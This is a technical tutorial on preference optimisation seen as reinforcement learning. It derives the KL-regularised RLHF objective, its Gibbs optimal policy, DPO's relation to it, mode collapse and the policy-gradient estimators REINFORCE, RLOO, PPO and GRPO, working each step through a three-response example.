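# Preference optimisation as reinforcement learning: objectives, optima, gradients and convergence

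## Policies, preferences and rewards: the setting

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons. Someone marks which of two responses to a prompt is better, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. These methods are appealing because most people can choose between two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

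Developers can use the comparisons to improve a model in two ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate model that scores responses, then trains the language model by trial and error to score well. The alternative is to apply a loss directly to the preferred and rejected responses, without a scoring model. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same objective that RLHF maximises. Both approaches have been used heavily. The first versions of ChatGPT relied on RLHF, and Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on post-training, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models whose developers used DPO or a closely related method. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

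### A language model as a policy

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y of m tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_m|x, y₁, …, y_m₋₁)

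If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.4 given the first, the two-token response has probability 0.2. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*, and π is a policy with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. The subscript in π_θ shows that the probabilities depend on the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts.

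*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes its subject as a class of methods for sequential decisions, in which an agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent acts again, aiming for the largest expected sum of rewards. Text generation can be described this way, with each token as an action and the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state. But the environment then only appends the latest token, and the reward is zero until the response ends. Murphy therefore also treats the entire response as a single action, which earns a reward and ends the episode. This is called a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machine that pays out once per pull, with the prompt as the context. The expected reward is the same under either description, so nothing is lost by using the simpler one. The simpler description is not adequate for long dialogues or for models that use external tools, because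 there one action changes what the model faces next.

A small example will serve for all the calculations. There is one prompt and there are three possible responses, A, B and C:

| Response | Reference probability π_ref | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |

The *reference policy* π_ref is the fixed model from which fine-tuning starts. Here it favours A, the worst response, and generates C, the best one, only a fifth of the time. The parameter β = 1 sets the strength of a penalty introduced below. Any three non-negative numbers that sum to 1 make a valid policy for this prompt, and a policy is *tabular* if its probabilities can be chosen this freely. With only three responses, every sum fits on a line. Real language models are not tabular, and they have far too many possible responses to list. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng,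 Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, which already allows more than 10⁵¹ different responses of ten tokens.

### KL divergence

Fine-tuning moves a policy away from π_ref, and the theory needs a measure of how far. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

For each response, the formula takes the natural log of the ratio of the new probability to the old, then averages these logs, weighted by the new probabilities. The result is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

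Suppose fine-tuning has moved the policy in the example to π = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.2·log(0.2/0.5) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.3) + 0.6·log(0.6/0.2) = −0.183 − 0.081 + 0.659 = 0.395

Individual terms can be negative, but the total cannot. Exchanging the two policies gives 0.360, so the order of the arguments matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For a policy that always generates C, the divergence from π_ref is log(1/0.2) = 1.609, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because that policy gives A and B zero probability. RLHF puts the trained policy first, so the divergence is large when that policy concentrates on responses that π_ref almost never generates. If π_ref gave C a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.2, the policy that always generates C would have a divergence of 6.2.

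### The Bradley–Terry model

People's choices are noisy. Two labellers with the same pair of responses in front of them may disagree, so a model of preferences has to supply a probability. The usual one carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a reward r(x,y), a single number for its quality, and that a labeller prefers y to y′ with probability

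P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp r(x,y) / ( exp r(x,y) + exp r(x,y′) ) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give σ(0) = ½, a coin toss.

Zeng and colleagues show one way to derive the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to economists' models of choice. They assume that a labeller perceives each reward with some random error added and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the logistic formula gives the exact chance of picking y. A different kind of error would give a different curve, so the Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about how people err as well as about what they like.

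For the running example the three preference probabilities are:

- B over A: σ(1 − 0) = 0.731
- C over B: σ(2 − 1) = 0.731
- C over A: σ(2 − 0) = 0.881

The first two probabilities correspond to odds of e to 1, about 2.72 to 1, and the third to odds of e² to 1, about 7.39 to 1. The odds multiply along the chain from A to B to C, so the first two probabilities determine the third. Real labellers' preferences may not follow this rule, and if their majority preferences form a cycle, no assignment of rewards can reproduce them.

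The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so rewards of (10, 11, 12) would produce the same three probabilities as (0, 1, 2), and no number of comparisons could distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone, r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x). This constant may differ between prompts, so a response with reward 12 to one prompt need not be better than a response with reward 3 to another. Comparisons can determine the scale of the rewards, however. Doubling the rewards from (0, 1, 2) to (0, 2, 4) raises the probability of B over A from 0.731 to 0.881, a change that enough labels would reveal.

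### Two-stage RLHF

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate good responses written by people. The fine-tuned model serves as π_ref. Training on preferences follows, in two stages.

**Fitting the reward model.** Labellers compare pairs of responses, typically pairs that π_ref itself has generated, and each comparison becomes a triple (x, y_w, y_l) of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. In a specimen from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one advises saying you were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The reward model r_φ is commonly a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training picks the parameters φ under which the recorded choices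 are most probable according to the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimising

L(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) ) ]

with the average E running over the triples in the dataset. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression on the difference of two rewards.

Suppose that, in the example, many labellers compare A with B and 73.1% choose B. Let d be the gap r_φ(B) − r_φ(A). The average loss is 0.693 at d = 0, falls to its minimum of 0.582 at d = 1, and rises to 0.855 at d = 3, because exaggerating the gap greatly increases the loss on the 26.9% of comparisons where the labeller chose A. The fit therefore recovers the true gap of 1. This depends on the logarithm. Without it, the objective is the average of σ itself, which keeps rising as d grows, so a 73% majority would make the fitted gap grow without bound. Murphy first writes the goal as maximising this average and calls the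 logarithmic version equivalent, but the two are not interchangeable.

All this assumes that some setting of φ can express the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) identifies this condition, called *realisability*, as the key assumption behind the two-stage pipeline.

**Maximising the objective.** The second stage holds the reward model fixed and looks for the policy with the highest value of

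J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β · E[ KL(π‖π_ref) ]

The first average is over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and the second is over prompts alone. This is the KL-regularised objective, and β sets how strongly it penalises moving away from π_ref. Some authors use τ = 1/β instead. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, so a policy far from π_ref can get high scores for responses that no labeller would endorse. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

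The running example makes the trade visible:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from π_ref | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the reference | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 1.400 | 0.395 | 1.005 |
| (0, 0, 1), always C | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 |

The policy that always generates the best response gets the most reward but has the lowest J of the three. The maximum of J lies somewhere in between and has an exact formula. The free constant in the Bradley–Terry model doesn't change the order of the policies. Adding 10 to every reward, for example, adds 10 to every entry in the table's last column.

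Developers can't compute these averages for a real model, because the sums run over every possible response, so they sample instead. The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts θ using an estimate of the gradient of J, called the policy gradient. J has a gradient in θ, although Rafailov and colleagues describe the objective as not differentiable because text is discrete. Derivatives can't pass through the sampling of a token, so the gradient has to be estimated from samples.

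### Whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether DPO is reinforcement learning. It trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs with a classification loss, without sampling responses or building r_φ, and Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free". ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* doubts that even RLHF deserves its name, since it is at best a contextual bandit and its sampling stage adds no new information about what people prefer. However, the DPO loss is derived from the optimum of J, and the trained policy is also a reward model, a point that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers often misunderstood. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, accordingly class DPO as an offline method, one that learns from a dataset fixed beforehand. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery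 of DPO*, trace the confusion to the mismatch between DPO's supervised loss and its reinforcement-learning origin. Much of the disagreement is about terminology, because "reinforcement learning" can mean a problem (maximise expected reward) or a set of techniques (sample, score, adjust), and DPO addresses the problem without using the techniques. The argument about information is more substantive and is correct about the labels, but it does not show that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, because a fitted reward model also scores responses that no labeller compared, and only RLHF trains on those.

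## The KL-regularised objective and its optimal policy

The best policy in the last table, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), had J = 1.005. The highest value any policy can reach is 1.027, and exactly one policy reaches it.

### Deriving the optimal policy

A tabular policy can be chosen separately for each prompt, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt x. The unknowns are the probabilities π(y), which must sum to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces that constraint, and the function to maximise becomes

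Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ_y π(y)·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − λ·( Σ_y π(y) − 1 )

Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the factor:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x,y)/β )

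This is the target policy, which many papers call a Gibbs distribution or an exponential tilt of π_ref. It is the unique maximum because J is strictly concave in π. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) explains that this concavity holds because the expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the penalty is strictly convex.

On the running example, with β = 1:

| Response | π_ref | exp(r/β) | Product | π* |
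|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The products sum to Z = 2.793, so log Z = 1.027. Adding 10 to every reward would multiply each product and Z by e¹⁰, leaving π* unchanged. The additive constant that comparisons can't determine therefore doesn't affect the target policy.

### How much every other policy loses

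Taking logs in the formula for π* and substituting into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π‖π*) = E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + log Z ] = KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

with the averages over responses from π. The first two terms on the right are −J(π)/β. Rearranged, for a single prompt:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

With many prompts, both terms are averaged over prompts. The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero at π* and negative for every other policy, which proves again that the optimum is unique. The magnitude of the second term is exactly how far the objective at π falls below its maximum.

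| Policy (A, B, C) | J | KL from π* |
|---|---|---|
| π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 1.005 | 0.022 |
| (0, 0, 1), always C | 0.391 | 0.637 |
| π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.027 | 0 |

With β = 1, each row sums to 1.027, up to rounding. The divergence here is from π to π*. It is easy to confuse with the divergence in the penalty, which is from π to π_ref.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that if the model can express only some policies, the one with the highest J is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), whether or not π* is among them. Reinforcement learning on J is in this sense an attempt to match π*, and the reward matters only through how it shapes π*.

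### What β controls

| β | π* (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.465, 0.308, 0.227) | 0.762 | 0.003 |
| 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.350 | 0.323 |
| 0.5 | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) | 1.764 | 0.915 |
| 0.2 | (0.0001, 0.010, 0.990) | 1.990 | 1.548 |

As β goes to infinity, exp(r/β) goes to 1 for every response and π* approaches π_ref. As β goes to 0, π* concentrates on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the limiting policy divides the probability among them in proportion to π_ref.

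The same β can have very different effects with different reference models. Dymetman shows this for a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If π_ref is right with probability q, the target policy is right with probability σ( log(q/(1−q)) + 1/β ). For the target policy to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if π_ref is right 10% of the time, about 0.455 if π_ref is right half the time, and infinite if π_ref is already right 90% of the time.

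If π_ref(y) = 0, then π*(y) = 0 for every β > 0, however large the reward, because any policy that gave y some probability would have an infinite penalty. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, but the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. Suppose π_ref generates an excellent answer with probability 10⁻²⁰ and a mediocre one with probability 0.01. For π* to generate them equally often, the excellent answer needs a reward 41.4·β higher. At β = 0.01 that is only 0.41, so π* could well favour the excellent answer, but training would still have to sample it before reinforcing it. *SAGE* (2026) likewise describes limited exploration within the support of π_ref as the trade-off for the stability that the penalty brings.

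### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to sum to 1. The formula for π* has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior.

The evidence is an invented event O, "this response is optimal", with P(O|y) = exp(r(y)/β). A probability can't exceed 1, so r(y) can't be positive. If the reward has an upper bound, subtracting that bound meets this condition without changing π*. In the running example, subtracting 2 gives rewards of (−2, −1, 0) and likelihoods of (0.135, 0.368, 1). The likelihoods weighted by the prior sum to P(O) = 0.378, and the posterior is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), as before.

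This suggests a way to sample from π* without training anything. Draw a response from π_ref, keep it with probability P(O|y), and otherwise discard it and draw again. In the example 37.8% of draws survive. With a real model and a small β almost none would, which is a reason to train a policy instead. Fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior is called variational inference, and the function that it maximises, the evidence lower bound, is J/β with the shifted rewards:

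log P(O) = J(π)/β + KL(π‖π*) ≥ J(π)/β

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory and notes that the argument is the standard justification of variational inference.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They note that maximising reward without a divergence term degrades the text, while generative distributional control gets comparable results without reinforcement learning by minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction. They conclude that these methods succeed because they minimise a divergence. This can't be settled algebraically, because the identity makes the reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions equivalent for every policy. The case for the Bayesian description is strongest when exp(r/β) is a probability. If r is the log probability that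 a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then π* is exactly π_ref conditioned on the text being inoffensive. When the reward is fitted to preferences, β is a free choice, and halving it is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also don't explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) during training. The form of π* partly explains this pattern. When β is large, the gain in expected reward of π* over π_ref is approximately √(2·Var(r)·KL), with the variance taken under π_ref. Even at β = 1, this approximation gives 0.63 in the running example, close to the true gain of 0.65. The explanation is incomplete because a policy partway through training need not be optimal for any β.

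The KL penalty may matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence.

### Penalising the divergence in the other direction

KL(π‖π_ref), the divergence in J, is usually called the *reverse* KL, and KL(π_ref‖π) the *forward* KL. Replacing one by the other changes the optimum. The derivative condition becomes

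r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) − Λ = 0, so π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is again a multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and must be larger than every reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive this solution and stress that it belongs to a different family from π*. In general Λ has to be found numerically. For the running example at β = 1 it is 2.353, and the optimal policy is (0.212, 0.222, 0.566). Its expected reward of 1.353 almost equals that of π*, but it keeps more of A, the worst response, and less of B.

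The difference is much larger when β is small. At β = 0.1, the probability of A is 0.025 under the forward penalty and about 5 in a billion under the reverse penalty. As β decreases, the probability of a poor response falls in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially in 1/β under the reverse penalty.

The two penalties also differ on responses that π_ref never generates. The forward KL averages over responses from π_ref, so it doesn't directly penalise a policy for giving probability to other responses. If the example also includes a response D, with reward 4 and reference probability zero, D's optimal probability under the reverse penalty is zero. Under the forward penalty at β = 1, the optimum is (0.125, 0.1, 0.1) for A, B and C, and 0.675 for D. If the reward model has scored D too highly, the forward penalty does little to stop the policy from generating it.

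The identity for J doesn't carry over either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of the forward-penalised objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. So the usual claim that forward KL "covers" a distribution's modes (its separate regions of high probability) while reverse KL "seeks" one of them doesn't automatically apply to KL penalties.

In experiments, the better direction for the KL penalty has depended on the purpose. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse penalty worked better for training a small Qwen3 model on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's output more random than was useful. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how well models kept their mathematical skill during later training on chat. On a scale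 where 100 is the model's mathematics score before chat training and 0 is its score after chat training with no penalty, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 73 with the forward penalty and 26 with the reverse, with nearly equal progress on chat. Both experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO's standard KL estimator has the gradient of the forward divergence (Zhang and Ba, 2026, *EMA Policy Gradient*), so developers who specify the reverse penalty may be applying the forward one.

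### Whether reinforcement learning must collapse onto one answer

Models often become less varied during reinforcement learning. Dymetman cites growing evidence of this from models trained against automatic checkers of correctness. A model's accuracy on a single attempt rises, but its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, sometimes falls below that of the model before training.

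Recent papers disagree about the cause of mode collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, even among equally good answers and whatever the regularisation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute it in *Beyond Mode Collapse* to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of the regularised objective itself often lacks diversity. The disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate the objective without a penalty, the optimum with one, and the path that training takes.

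When the objective is expected reward alone and one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy always generates that response. Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration or a perfect reward function wouldn't prevent this. If several responses tie for the highest reward, every policy that generates only those responses is optimal, whether it always repeats one of them or chooses among them with equal probability. In that case, the objective allows collapse to a single response but doesn't require it.

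What happens then depends on training. Sinha and colleagues study a tabular policy built from adjustable scores by a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. Under continuous gradient ascent on expected reward, they prove that

d/dt log( π(y)/π(y′) ) = π(y)·A(y) − π(y′)·A(y′)

where the advantage A(y) is r(y) minus the policy's current expected reward. Two equally good answers have equal advantages, so the more common one pulls ahead. Change the rewards in the running example to (0, 1, 1). B starts out 1.5 times as likely as C. Solving the equation shows that B is 4.8 times as likely by the time 99% of responses are correct, and 12.8 times as likely at 99.9%.

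The drift does occur, but Sinha and colleagues overstate its speed. They infer exponential growth, which would require constant advantages. The advantages of correct answers shrink towards zero as the policy stops making mistakes, and in this example the ratio eventually grows only as the square root of training time. Their theorem also assumes that the objective is expected reward without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty replaces r(y) with r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which at π* equals β·log Z for every response. All the advantages are then zero, so the drift stops.

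**The regularised optimum.** Dividing the formula for π* at one response by the formula at another removes Z:

log( π*(y)/π*(y′) ) = log( π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) ) + ( r(y) − r(y′) )/β

If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in π_ref for any β. With rewards (0, 1, 1) and β = 1, the target is (0.269, 0.439, 0.292), and B is still 1.5 times as likely as C. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that the optimum under a forward KL penalty also preserves these ratios.

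GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless count this as a failure of diversity when π_ref strongly favours one correct answer, because they define a policy as diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. That is a reasonable goal, but π_ref itself didn't meet it. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is greater than 1 whenever π_ref sometimes errs. Pass@k on the training prompts therefore can't be lower at the optimum than it was for π_ref, for any k, so any drop there must have a cause other than the objective's optimum.

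When β is small, a small difference in reward produces a very large difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues take two answers that are equally likely under π_ref and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the target policy favours the better one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Learned reward models almost never give two different answers exactly the same score, so with a small β the target policy is very close to collapse. π* does give every response a non-zero probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states that the KL penalty therefore prevents collapse. But a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would never be sampled in practice.

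The ratio formula also suggests a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues first set the reward of every good answer to that of a common good answer z, then add a bonus of β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)) to each good but rare answer y. The target policy then generates all good answers equally often. In the tied example at β = 1, C would receive a bonus of log 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and become as likely as B.

A small β makes small differences in reward decisive, but it also means that collapsing onto one of several tied answers barely lowers J. In the tied example at β = 0.001, the target is very nearly (0, 0.6, 0.4). A policy that always generates B falls short of the maximum J by 0.001·log(1/0.6), or about 0.0005. One wrong answer in 2,000 lowers J by about the same amount. An optimiser therefore gains far more from removing errors than from restoring C.

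Dymetman's experiments illustrate this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. One model can represent the target policy exactly. It starts at π_ref and follows the exact gradient of J, with no sampling noise, but still collapses when β is small. A more restricted model, whose last token can depend only on the middle one, puts 97% of its probability on one of the nine correct sequences at β = 0.1, partly because of that restriction.

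With a moderate penalty and a simple policy, training can reach a diverse optimum. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) use a task with 100 actions, where two separate groups of actions earn equal reward. GRPO covered both groups at every positive β they tried. On a path-finding task with a language model, however, GRPO's answers had fairly low diversity despite the penalty, and a bonus for varied answers increased diversity considerably.

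This evidence counts against reverse KL as the root cause. Li and colleagues reason that GRPO has no entropy bonus, so its target is the zero-temperature limit of a reward-weighted distribution, which they take to be a single best answer. But that limit includes every answer tied for the highest reward, and with a KL penalty the target is π* instead. Minimising reverse KL favours one mode only when the model can't represent the whole target. Otherwise the minimum is the target itself, with all its modes. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a case of this in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), using a mixture of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. Minimising reverse KL to a target that contains both curves keeps both, whereas minimising forward KL on new data alone drives the old curve's weight to zero. Li and colleagues improved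 solution quality on a set of hard optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9% by adding a term that matches the policy to a reward-weighted distribution over each group of samples. This shows that the term helps, but not that reverse KL caused the original collapse.

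## The policy gradient of the regularised objective

We can compute π* by hand when there are only three responses, but we can't compute Z(x) for a language model, so training increases J in small steps. Each step moves the parameters θ along the gradient ∇_θ J, the direction in which J increases fastest. A standard identity expresses this gradient as an average over the policy's responses, which we can estimate by sampling.

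### The log-derivative gradient

For a single prompt,

J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·( r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) )

The policy appears both in front of the bracket and inside it, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σ_y ∇π(y)·( r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ) − β·Σ_y π(y)·∇log π(y)

The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), so the second sum equals Σ_y ∇π(y). That is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it is zero. In the first sum, the same identity replaces ∇π(y) with π(y)·∇log π(y), which leaves an average over responses from π:

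∇J = E[ ( r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) )·∇log π(y) ]

Estimators of this form are called REINFORCE, a name from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Moving θ along ∇log π(y) makes y more likely, so the method is to sample a response, score it, and increase its probability in proportion to the score. The estimator doesn't need the derivative of r, so the reward can come from a neural network, a unit test or a person.

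The penalty changes only the reward, so training on J is ordinary policy gradient with r(y) replaced by R(y) = r(y) − r̂(y), which *Aligning to What?* (2025) calls the KL-shaped reward. Here r̂(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's *implicit reward*, the reward for which π would already be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. R depends on θ through π, but the second sum is zero, so an implementation can treat R as a constant and differentiate only log π(y).

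In the running example, let the parameters be three logits, the adjustable scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. The derivative of log π(y) with respect to the logit of response j is 1 − π(j) if j = y and −π(j) otherwise, so component j of the gradient is π(j)·(R(j) − E[R]). At π_ref the implicit rewards are zero and the expected reward is 0.7, which gives

∇J = ( 0.5·(0 − 0.7), 0.3·(1 − 0.7), 0.2·(2 − 0.7) ) = (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26)

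The first step lowers A and raises the other two, C most of all.

### Baselines

A gradient estimate from a single sampled response is very noisy. At π_ref, sampling A gives (0, 0, 0), sampling B gives (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) and sampling C gives (−1, −0.6, 1.6). The average of these estimates, weighted by the sampling probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is the exact gradient, but none of them is close to it.

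The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b from the reward. If b doesn't depend on the sampled response, then E[b·∇log π(y)] = b·Σ_y ∇π(y) = 0, so the expected gradient stays the same. The variance, summed over the three components, is 0.82 without a baseline and 0.25 with b = 0.7, the expected reward. Setting b = 1.01 would lower the variance further, to 0.19, but the expected reward comes close and is easy to estimate.

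Baselines matter more when the rewards come from comparisons, because comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant. Rewards of (10, 11, 12) have the same true gradient as (0, 1, 2), but without a baseline the variance of the estimate is 75. With b = 10.7, the variance is again 0.25.

### The pairwise form

Comparing two samples removes the constant without any baseline. Draw y and y′ independently from π, and write Δr = r(y) − r(y′) and Δr̂ = r̂(y) − r̂(y′). Then

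∇J = ½·E[ (Δr − Δr̂)·( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) ) ]

To check this, we substitute R(y) − R(y′) for Δr − Δr̂ and multiply out, which gives four products. Two of them each average to E[R(y)·∇log π(y)], which is ∇J. The other two pair the reward of one response with ∇log π of the other, and they average to zero because the responses are independent and ∇log π averages to zero.

In the logits, ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) is simply +1 for y and −1 for y′. Each pair of responses therefore moves probability between its own two members, by π(y)·π(y′)·(Δr − Δr̂). At π_ref:

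- B against A: 0.3 · 0.5 · 1 = 0.15 towards B
- C against B: 0.2 · 0.3 · 1 = 0.06 towards C
- C against A: 0.2 · 0.5 · 2 = 0.20 towards C

B gains 0.15 from A and loses 0.06 to C, a net gain of 0.09. The other two components are −0.35 and 0.26, as before.

Each pair of responses contributes to the gradient until the gap in their implicit rewards equals the gap in their rewards, and the contribution changes sign if the policy overshoots. At (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the implicit reward of C exceeds that of B by 1.50, although the true gap is only 1. The gradient there is (−0.018, 0.080, −0.062), so a small ascent step lowers the probability of C, even though C is the best response. When the gaps match for every pair, the policy is π*. Preference losses such as DPO's also compare responses in pairs, but they weight the mismatch between the gaps differently.

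### RLOO, PPO and GRPO

**REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO)** draws K responses to the same prompt and uses the average shaped reward of the other K − 1 as the baseline for each one. Lambert explains that this is exactly unbiased because leaving a response out of its own baseline makes the baseline independent of it. With K = 2, the RLOO estimate is the pairwise form for one pair, ½·(R(y₁) − R(y₂))·(∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)). With larger K, it is the average of that expression over all K(K−1)/2 pairs in the group. At π* every response has the same R, so every RLOO estimate is exactly zero, with no sampling noise.

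**PPO.** Proximal policy optimisation takes its baseline from a critic, a second network trained to predict the expected reward. Zeng and colleagues point out that RLOO reduces variance without keeping a critic in memory. PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the responses come from an older policy π_old, so PPO weights each one by the ratio ρ = π(y)/π_old(y). In the whole-response version that Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, it maximises

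E[ min( ρ·A(y), clip(ρ, 1−δ, 1+δ)·A(y) ) ]

where the average is over responses from π_old, A(y) is the reward minus its average under π_old, and clip confines ρ to the range from 1−δ to 1+δ. The weighting by ρ corrects for the old samples. The clipping then switches off the gradient from any response whose probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. Starting from π_ref with δ = 0.2, C stops contributing once its probability reaches 0.24, and A once it falls to 0.4.

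Clipping changes the objective that PPO maximises on a given batch but not the stationary points of training, at least with exact advantages, because ρ = 1 at the start of each batch and the gradient there is the ordinary policy gradient. He, Qu and colleagues, in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, describe clipping as keeping the new policy close to the current one and the KL penalty as keeping it close to the reference, and argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the trade-off between the two.

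PPO's additions to REINFORCE may be unnecessary for language models. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared plain REINFORCE with PPO on several datasets and base models, and REINFORCE's win rate was 3.2% to 20.3% higher. RLOO outperformed PPO and DPO throughout.

**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimisation also samples a group of K responses and drops the critic. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio and sets the advantage of response i to

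A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_K) ) / std(r₁, …, r_K)

The group mean includes r_i, so it isn't independent of the response. The effect is mild, because r_i minus the group mean equals (K−1)/K times the RLOO advantage. If the KL penalty were part of the reward, this would only shorten each step. But GRPO adds the penalty as a separate loss, which this factor doesn't scale, so the penalty is effectively K/(K−1) times as strong, or a third stronger for groups of four.

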